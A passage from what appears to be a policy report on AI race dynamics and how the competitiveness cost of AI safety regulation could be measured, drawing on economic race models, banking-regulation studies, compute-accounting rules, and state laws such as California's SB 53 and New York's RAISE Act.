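Shared minimum standards would help, as the Basel accords did for banks. Wong and Fedasiuk warn that China is already promoting its own standards in the United Nations and in developing countries. If those countries adopt them, Chinese companies will sell there more easily and American companies will face extra costs. American companies could therefore lose customers if the United States stays out of rule-making, a risk missing from the usual argument about competitiveness.

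### Chips, energy and talent

Other advantages may matter so much that a safety rule makes little difference to a country's lead. The largest is access to chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

In Gan's model, research speed rises only with the square root of computing power, so a developer with ten times as much does research about 3.2 times as fast, all else equal. A rule that took a tenth of a developer's research chips would slow its research by about 5%, or roughly 19 days of progress a year. The developer could avoid that slowdown, at least for a while, by moving chips from serving customers to research.

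Gan also calculates that a follower six months behind would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader. Without its chip advantage, the leader would thus have 7.6 fewer months in which to be careful, which is more than twice Amodei's longest proposed wait. A government worried about its lead would have more reason to fear a large shipment of chips to its rival than a single 90-day delay.

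The United States has an advantage in talent too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Strict rules could weaken this advantage if researchers moved to avoid them, though experience with pollution rules gives little reason to expect many companies to leave.

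China has an advantage in energy because it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Cheap and plentiful power would help Chinese developers most if they could get enough chips to use it. AI safety rules don't affect this advantage, so an American government that wanted to protect the country's lead could build power plants without relaxing those rules.

Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because advanced chips are hard to make in China. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has said that the gap may actually be widening. In the longer run, smuggling, renting chips through the cloud, or better Chinese factories could narrow the gap. A safety rule that would use up little of the United States' lead now may use up more of it then.

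### Why one firm can't bear a cost that all could bear

Even a rich developer may refuse to spend more on safety if doing so would let its rivals get ahead. Economists have modeled this problem for more than a decade. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has the simplest model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds powerful AI first, and its *s* is the probability that this AI doesn't cause a disaster.

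When all teams know one another's capability, the leading team chooses

*s* = *Δ* ÷ *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. *Δ* is its lead over the second team. *e* stands for enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, and enmity is 1. The leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it alone chose complete safety, its score would fall to 0.2, and the second team could win with any safety level below 0.7. But if a rule made both teams choose complete safety, their scores would be 0.2 and −0.1. The leader would still win, with no disaster, because the rule subtracts the same amount from each team's capability and so preserves the whole lead.

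In the model, a lead is also useful for safety, because a leader with a lead of 0.6 would choose a safety level of 0.6 without any rule. Protecting the American lead therefore doesn't have to conflict with requiring safety work. A leader can use its lead to be careful, and the lead helps safety only if the leader is allowed to use it this way.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's safety is

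*A* × *X*^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*),

where *X* is the computing power it spends on safety, *p* is its model's performance, and *A* and *α* describe how productive safety work is. The size of the safety tax depends on *θ*. If *θ* is 1 and *α* is ½, doubling performance halves safety, and the developer needs four times as much safety computing to restore it. If *θ* is zero, better performance doesn't make safety any harder.

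In this model, giving one developer much cheaper computing power than its rivals can make a disaster as unlikely as one likes, because that developer can win the race and still afford safety. But a small advantage can make a disaster more likely. Export controls that keep a rival far behind might therefore make safety more affordable, while weak ones could intensify the race. Jensen and colleagues model a one-time choice, so their results don't show how long a real advantage would last.

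Real developers can watch one another and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose their speed at every moment. Safety methods improve at a fixed rate *g*, measured against a top speed of 1 for the firms. If the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety methods can handle, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and fall at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on *λ*, the average danger of racing:

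- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain lasting restraint.
- If it is above (1 − *g*) × *α*, they no longer both race all the time.
- In between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself.

In one of the paper's examples, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. A firm with a small lead expects profits of 0.345, relative to its starting profits, if it keeps racing. It expects slightly less, 0.340, if it slows down alone until its rival catches up and both then race. But if the firms started level and both kept within what safety methods could handle, each would expect 0.400. A law could move both firms to this better outcome, and in this range neither would gain by breaking the law. At lower levels of danger, each firm would gain by breaking it, so the regulator would have to keep enforcing it.

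This is close to what the companies say. Fudenberg and Koh's other paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), notes that Demis Hassabis was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. In the paper's model, if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. If they learn of a stop too slowly, or trust each other too little, they may race until disaster.

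Armstrong and colleagues find that teams usually take more risks when they know how close their rivals are, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their AI models. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so a leader uses the information only to judge how much safety it can keep without losing its lead. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so each knows that abandoning restraint will restart the race. Frontier developers release new AI models every few months and can respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic, and their result supports reporting duties that cover internal models.

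The effect of a safety rule also depends on which companies it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyzes a theoretical case in which one company builds a general AI model and others adapt it for particular uses. In this case, a weak rule that covers only the companies adapting the model can backfire. A suitable standard for both can make the product safer and better than it would be without regulation, because each side can rely on the other to do its part.

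If a developer complains that a safety requirement would put it behind competitors in its own country, that is an argument for applying the requirement to all of them. If the competitors are abroad, it is an argument for an international agreement, or for keeping the national rule light enough that the country keeps its lead.

### Whether a small loss could be decisive

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects the idea that a country should give up safety rules to stay ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that this "Regulation Sacrifice" depends on three false assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that rules slow innovation a lot, and that racing ahead makes a country safer. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

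That evidence shows that capabilities spread quickly, but a lead can still last. A Chinese developer may match each American model within about seven months, yet Epoch AI has found that American models have held first place continuously since 2023. A short lead also weakens part of Abiri's own case, because a 2.5-month delay uses up a third of a 7.5-month lead but all of a 2.5-month one.

Abiri is right that many rules cost little, which fits the evidence on paperwork and reporting duties, but he goes too far in suggesting that regulation often speeds up innovation. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, but studies of many industries have found that the gains from such innovation usually don't cover the cost of the rules. His strongest point is that if rivals can copy an American model within months, racing to build a dangerous capability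 also means they get it sooner.

The opposing case is that the country that comes second could lose everything. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human intellectual work) in which the loser gets almost nothing. The winner's AI would advance its research and military so quickly that the loser could never catch up. If that is right, even a one-day lead at the finish is enough to win, and a country that lost that lead because of a safety rule would lose everything.

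Tan also finds that fear of a disaster doesn't slow such a race. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the first powerful AI causes a disaster that harms each country by *D*, and that otherwise the country that built it gains *V*. That country expects 0.8 × *V* − 0.2 × *D*, and the other expects −0.2 × *D*. The difference is 0.8 × *V* however large *D* is, so each country prefers to go first.

*D* cancels out only because the chance of disaster is the same whoever wins and however long they wait. If a delay makes a disaster less likely, the leader has to weigh that benefit against the greater risk of losing. The table gives the chance that the follower finishes first if the lead at the finish follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five months.

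| Expected lead without the rule | No delay | Rule costs 1.25 months of lead | Rule costs 2.5 months of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 months | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 months | 34% | 44% | 54% |

This example assumes that losing the race is as bad as a disaster, and that the chance of disaster is 25% without the rule. With an expected lead of 7.5 months, a rule that shortens the lead by 1.25 months is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster below about 22%. If the rival is independent and the rule shortens the lead by the full 2.5 months, it must lower the chance below about 17%. With an expected lead of only two months, losing 2.5 months would not be worthwhile even if the rule removed all danger of disaster.

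These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the argument about a decisive loss works only if the race has a finish line, the rival is close, and losing is about as bad as a disaster. If losing were only half as bad, the rule that shortens a 7.5-month lead by 2.5 months would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster to about 21% or less. People who disagree about how bad a Chinese victory would be can therefore disagree about the rule even if they agree on how much it would shorten the lead.

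In Gan's model, a country can lose its lead and still win the race. In one case, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly continues and overtakes it. The leader still finishes first, a few months after it restarts, because the follower no longer has anyone to copy and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same stage. The follower would benefit only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for example in a cyberattack. The result depends on the leader keeping its advantage in research, so it would not hold against a rival with as many chips.

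But the same model also contains the best argument against some safety rules. If the follower keeps racing, limiting which model the leader may use for research, or capping its monthly risk, makes the leader's own work safer but makes a catastrophe somewhere in the world more likely. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up using very capable but less safe models. Amodei's waiting period is a rule of this kind, although it is temporary and he would combine it with export controls.

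An early pause does much better in the model. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29%, and a pause by both lowers it to 27%. These percentages rest on the AI Futures Project's pessimistic judgments and on an assumption that the danger ends once either country finishes, so they are more useful for comparison than as estimates of the risk. They suggest that a country with a comfortable lead could get most of the benefit of a joint pause by slowing down early, without waiting for its rival to agree.

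Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize, so that coming second is less disastrous. He does not conclude that countries should drop their safety rules. The belief that a small loss could be decisive is therefore a reason to seek rules that bind both sides. It is a serious objection to a long national delay late in a close race, but a weak one to the reporting and testing duties now in American law, which barely delay anyone.

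## What data would measure the cost

Nobody has yet measured how much competitiveness a frontier developer has lost because of a safety rule. The existing estimates come from forecasts, theoretical models and totals that companies publish about themselves. California's SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, so researchers could start measuring its effect, but the companies hold most of the records needed to do so.

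### The quantity to estimate

The competitiveness cost of a rule is the difference between two positions:

cost = *Y*₀ − *Y*₁.

*Y*₁ is the developer's position relative to its rivals with the rule in force, and *Y*₀ is the position it would have had on the same date without the rule. Position could be measured as months of lead over a particular rival or as a share of sales. *Y*₀ includes the effect of safety work the developer would have done voluntarily, so the difference between *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ leaves that work out of the cost. If the rule also slows rivals, *Y*₁ includes that effect.

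The figures a company can most easily supply are different ones, as a hypothetical developer shows.

| | With the rule | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety spending | $300 million | $270 million | $30 million |
| Spending booked as compliance | $20 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Lead over the strongest rival | 5.8 months | 6 months | 0.2 months |

The $300 million total is ten times what the rule made the developer spend. The $20 million total is too low because the finance department booked the chips for extra tests as research. Neither total can be converted into the six days of lead the developer lost, because that loss depends on what it would otherwise have done with the people and chips, and on its rivals.

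Researchers also have to state which other laws they assume are already in force. If complying with either of two similar state laws alone would cost a developer $500,000 and complying with both would cost $600,000, whichever law comes later adds only $100,000.

### Records for each kind of cost

| Cost | Record needed | Who holds it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Hours by task | Developer, outside law firms and auditors | Staff log product work as compliance |
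| Computing power | Chip-hours by purpose | Developer, partly its cloud provider | Developer relabels capability research as safety |
| Performance | Paired tests, safeguard on and off | Developer, outside testers | Developer picks tests that suit its case |
| Delay | Dates when a model was ready and when it went on sale | Developer; release dates are public | "Ready" is a matter of opinion |
| Lost position | Contracts won and lost, with reasons | Developer, its customers | Sales staff blame the rule for a high price |

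Lawyers usually record their hours by task, but few engineers do, so a company could ask a random sample of staff, at random times, what they are working on. That would be more reliable than asking managers at the end of the year how much time a law took.

A loss of performance is the easiest effect of a safeguard to measure, because a tester can test the model with and without the safeguard. Suppose a model passes 700 of 1,000 tasks without a filter and 690 with it. If the tester used different tasks for the two versions, the one-point loss would have a margin of error of about 4 points. If the tester used the same tasks, only those where the two versions' results differ would add noise. If 30 tasks fail only with the filter and 20 fail only without it, the margin shrinks to 1.4 points, and about 2,000 tasks would be enough to detect a one-point loss. This works less well for a safeguard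 built in during training, because the developer would have to train a second model without it, which few would do at full size.

Delay is harder to measure, because several things hold up a release at once. If required tests end on day *s* and everything else is ready on day *o*, the tests delay the release by

the larger of *s* − *o* and zero.

A developer can test a model while it prepares enough chips to serve customers. Thirty days of testing then delay the release by five days if the chips take 25 days to prepare, and not at all if they take 40. A company that reported the full 30 days as the delay caused by the rule would be overstating it.

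The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to publish each new model's release date, but not the date when it was otherwise ready for release. A regulator could define "ready" by a timestamped event, such as the last change to the model's weights, although developers often keep adjusting a model while they test it.

Researchers should ask customers as well as sales staff about lost contracts. They should also count contracts that a developer won because of its safety testing. A hospital or bank may prefer a supplier that an outside body has checked, and a study that recorded only losses would overstate the cost.

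### Counting computing power

Governments and industry bodies have published detailed rules for counting computing power to decide which models a law covers, but a cost study needs much of what those rules leave out.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks developers to count computation that adds to a model's capabilities, including computation used to generate training data that they later discard. Developers may leave out purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and deliberate attacks on the model to find its weaknesses, and exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. A testing rule would mostly add diagnostic work, and a developer might cut exploratory research to make room for it.

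The arithmetic is still useful. The European Commission lets developers calculate

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* each chip's top speed and *U* the share of that speed it achieves. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 6.5 × 10^23 operations if the chips ran at half their top speed. By the same formula, safety tests that took 10,000 chip-hours would use about 1.8 × 10^22 operations, or 2.7% as many.

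Chip-hours measure cost better than the number of operations does. If a safeguard makes chips wait for data, *U* falls and the developer pays for more chip-hours, but the number of operations stays the same.

The Commission also accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. That margin is tolerable for a threshold, but far too wide for calculating safety's share by subtracting everything else from the total. If safety takes 6% of a developer's computing power, even a 10% error in the total is larger than that whole share. To measure it, developers would have to label each job when they run it.

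*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) comes closer to what a cost study needs because it recommends itemized reports that cover all of a project's costs and computing power. It argues against leaving out discarded branches of a training run, and against other choices in the *Issue Brief*, which is guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Full coverage matters more than it used to. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training computation when the EU drafted the AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on later stages and on data that other models generate.

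*Practical Principles* would also exempt work that a developer does only to reduce risks to society. This avoids penalizing safety work, but it gives developers another reason to relabel product research as safety, because exempt work doesn't count toward the threshold. One remedy is a third label for work that serves both purposes, which would show how much the safety share depends on labeling. If 6% of chip-hours went only to safety and 4% to mixed work, the safety share would be between 6% and 10%.

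Outsiders can check only part of this. Gan cites research showing that a cloud provider can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but finds that separating safety research from capability research is harder. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also examines the problem of verifying undeclared training runs.

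### Firms on either side of a threshold

When a law applies only to firms above a certain size, some may stay small to avoid it. Economists can infer the law's cost from how much business those firms give up. If a bank forgoes $400,000 a year in profit to stay under the threshold, the rules above the threshold must cost it at least that much.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, applied this idea to the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law after the 2008 crisis. The act added rules for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and more rules for those above $50 billion. After it passed, unusually many banks had assets just below those thresholds. Alvero and colleagues compared the costs implied by this pattern with the results of other methods.

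| Method | Cost of Dodd-Frank to banks |
|---|---|
| Surveys of banks | 1.8% to 9.9% of profits |
| Banks gathering below the thresholds | 0.41% to 0.52% of profits |
| Covered and exempt banks, before and after | No significant rise in expenses |
| Banks just above and just below $10 billion | Almost no difference in expenses |

For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the second row works out to about $4.2 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. The surveys' figures were 3 to 24 times as high. The method also passed several checks. It showed no cost before the law passed, or at round asset levels such as $20 billion, where no rule begins. When Congress relaxed the law in 2018, the estimated cost fell by half at the lower threshold and almost disappeared at the upper one.

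CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) describes a similar study of American listed companies. The implied cost for a firm near the $75 million threshold for stricter audit rules was $122,000 a year, or 1.3% of its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The study's estimates were 10% to 70% below those in earlier research and surveys.

These results make surveys of AI companies look unreliable, but they don't offer a ready alternative. Bank assets in Alvero and colleagues' data grew by an average of 7.7% a year, so a typical bank takes about 2.7 years to go from 10% below a threshold to 10% above it, which gives it time to consider whether to stop growing. An AI developer whose revenue triples every year passes through the same range around California's and New York's $500 million line in just over two months. Staying below the line would mean turning away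 customers, so if no firms gathered there, that would show only that the duties cost less than very rapid growth is worth. Hardly any frontier developers are near the line at a given time, either.

### Before and after a law takes effect

A researcher could compare how covered and exempt developers change when a law begins. If other conditions affect both groups equally, the law's effect is

(change for covered firms) − (change for exempt firms).

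In a hypothetical case, five developers of each kind report how many more days they took to release a finished model after the law than before it.

| Group | Change for each developer, in days | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | +40, +20, +15, 0, 0 | +15 |
| Exempt | +30, +10, +5, 0, −10 | +7 |

The estimated effect is 15 − 7, or 8 days. Its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance could move it, is

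√[*s*² × (1 ÷ *n*₁ + 1 ÷ *n*₂)].

Here *s* is the typical spread within each group, about 15.7 days, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of firms. The result is almost 10 days, and with so few firms the 95% margin is 2.3 times that, or 23 days. The data are therefore consistent with anything from the law speeding up releases by 15 days to delaying them by 31. If the first developer's 40-day increase came from a failed training run and would otherwise have been zero, the estimated effect falls to zero.

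It would take almost 80 firms in each group to narrow the margin to five days. Counting models instead of firms helps less than one might hope. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that developers will have trained between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 operations, California's threshold, by the end of 2028. But models from one company share its managers, chips and habits. If each of *n* firms releases *m* models and the correlation between models from the same firm is *ρ*, they contain about as much information as

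*n* × *m* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

unrelated models. Five firms with ten models each and a correlation of 0.5 give the equivalent of nine models, not 50.

Exempt firms may also be a poor comparison because they are smaller, and the differences between small and large developers can change over the same period. Exempt firms may even gain from the law. If a covered firm loses $10 million in sales to an exempt one, the gap between their sales changes by $20 million, twice the covered firm's loss.

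The different start dates of state AI safety laws would let a researcher measure only the costs that the later laws add. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists California's law as starting in January 2026 and those of New York and Illinois in 2027. If the laws covered restaurants or builders, a researcher could compare the states. But a frontier developer sells the same model in all three, and California's law already covers most of the companies that New York's will.

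Alvero and colleagues found almost no cost this way, even with more than 15 years of data on banks with $3 billion to $40 billion in assets. They warn against concluding that Dodd-Frank cost banks nothing, because banks could avoid the rules by shrinking and because some costs, such as holding more capital, don't appear as expenses. Similarly, an AI study that counted only legal and audit bills would miss delay and lost performance.

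### Release dates in Europe and share prices

Many AI products have reached Europe later than the United States, and the release dates are public. The EU got Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, in 2023, almost four months after the United States. The delay was about ten months for Anthropic's chatbot Claude and under three months for OpenAI's video generator Sora.

All three reached Europe before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, so the gaps between their releases elsewhere and in Europe are a baseline for measuring the Act's effect. Privacy law held up Bard, for example, after Ireland's data regulator raised questions. A researcher could test whether the gap grew after August 2025, or after August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers. But if a developer finishes the European paperwork before releasing a model anywhere, the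 gap is zero even though the Act delayed the release everywhere. Release dates also can't separate the Act's effect from that of other European laws that changed in the same years.

Share prices react within minutes and reflect what investors expect a rule to cost over many years. An economist would estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market and treat the rest of the day's movement as the effect of the news:

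unexplained return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return).

A rule's cost is hard to detect in the share price of a very large company. Google's parent, Alphabet, was worth about $2 trillion when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. If its unexplained return typically varies by 1.5% a day, only a move of about 3%, or almost $60 billion, would stand out from the noise. A rule that cost Alphabet $100 million a year forever would lower its value by about $1 billion at a 10% discount rate, which is far too little to detect.

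Investors had also expected some chance of a veto. If they had put it at 60%, the news would have moved the price by only 40% of the bill's full cost. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had more at stake, had no publicly traded shares at the time. Anthropic has since applied to list on the Nasdaq, which would let researchers study the share price of a large company whose whole business is AI. That price would still measure only the private cost.

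### What bank regulators could observe

Economists who studied bank rules had much better data. American banks file a standard quarterly report on their loans, capital and expenses, and most of it is public. Researchers can use these reports to compare thousands of banks over decades with the same definitions. Supervisors can also inspect a bank's confidential records.

Regulators also collected data before they wrote the final Basel III rules. In 2010, the Basel Committee asked 263 banks in 23 countries and territories to recalculate their capital under the proposed definitions. The largest banks' common equity ratio fell from 11.1% to 5.7%. Central banks needed this exercise to know how far banks were from meeting the new requirements, and the official forecast of Basel III's cost started from its results.

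AI regulators have almost none of this data. A prospectus such as Anthropic's reports total computing costs, but no accounting standard defines a safety expense. New York placed its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks. But the office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By November it had opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general had announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

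Researchers will learn little about costs from the registration form, which the Act requires to identify a developer's names, offices, main owners and contacts. The office may add reporting duties that serve safety and transparency, but requiring cost data might go beyond that purpose. Large developers have to share the office's expenses, and that cost will be easy to find. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten developers paid equally, each would owe $500,000, close to the chatbots' highest estimate for the law's first-year paperwork.

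A regulator could still copy the Basel exercise. It could send every covered developer a draft form, ask them to complete it for a model already on sale, and record the staff hours, chip-hours and days it took. There are so few developers that including all of them would be cheap. The exercise would measure the cost of reports and tests well, but a developer can't try out a 90-day wait without bearing most of its cost.

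### A public register of forecasts

Few people check cost forecasts afterward. Congress's auditors, cited by Rinehart, found that federal agencies have little process for verifying a paperwork estimate once they start collecting the information. Of the 200 estimates the auditors reviewed, 76 gave no cost in dollars. Retrospective reviews of pollution rules also had too few usable forecasts.

Drug trials had a related problem, because companies could choose which results to emphasize after seeing them. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials unless the researchers had publicly registered their plans in advance. A register of cost forecasts could work similarly. Before a legislature or agency decided on a rule, developers, officials and outside researchers would each record a dated forecast of its cost, along with the version of the rule's text, the unit, the baseline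 and the data that would be used to check the forecast.

A useful entry might read: "If the June draft becomes law, required tests will delay our next release by 20 to 60 days, with 80% confidence." An established scoring rule for such ranges is

score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside it.

Lower scores are better. If the tests caused a 10-day delay, that forecast would score 40 + 10 × 10, or 140. An agency that forecast 5 to 15 days would score 10. A company that forecast 0 to 365 days to avoid being wrong would score 365. A forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the range it really believes.

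The register would have been useful in the dispute over the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule. Rinehart quotes no alternative figure from the three trade groups that objected to the official estimate. The only critic's figure he gives, $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company, came from the head of a cryptocurrency payments firm. President Trump revoked the order behind the rule in January 2025, so the estimates will not be tested against actual costs.

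Many forecasts of a bill's effects can't be checked because the bill fails, so forecasters should also record what they expect to happen without it. If a company predicts that it will test its next model for 30 days under a bill and 28 days without it, one of those numbers can be checked whether or not the bill passes. The two-day difference matters more, but estimating it still requires one of the study designs, and the margins of error will be wide because there are few developers.

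### Trade secrets and gaming

Developers have good reasons to keep some of these records private. A log of chip-hours by purpose could show a competitor which research a company is prioritizing, and a record of when models were ready could reveal how far ahead its unreleased models are.

New York's law is a partial model for collecting cost data. A developer may redact trade secrets from its published safety documents, but it must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to the state confidentially. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending such reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. States could collect and share cost records the same way.

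Publishing only totals protects companies less than it does in banking. If three developers together used 900,000 chip-hours for required tests, one that used 200,000 would know that the other two used 700,000. With two developers, each could work out the other's figure exactly. It would be safer to let approved researchers analyze the records on government computers and publish only their estimates. Delaying publication would also help, because models are replaced every few months and how a company divided its computing power two years ago is of little use to a competitor.

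Secrecy makes it easier for companies to distort their cost data, so someone has to check the records. A company that wants a rule repealed could overstate the cost by holding a finished model for an extra month and blaming the tests. One that wants the rule to bind its rivals could understate the cost by recording its own compliance work as ordinary research. New York bans developers from making misleading statements about their catastrophic risks or safety frameworks, but the ban doesn't cover their claims about cost.

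Inspectors could compare chip-hours with cloud bills, and the date of a required test with the launch date marketing staff had planned. A developer could also file a digital fingerprint of each record when it creates the record. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but it will no longer match if the developer alters the record before an audit. A matching fingerprint can't prove that the original entry was honest, so auditors would still need to interview the engineers who ran the jobs.
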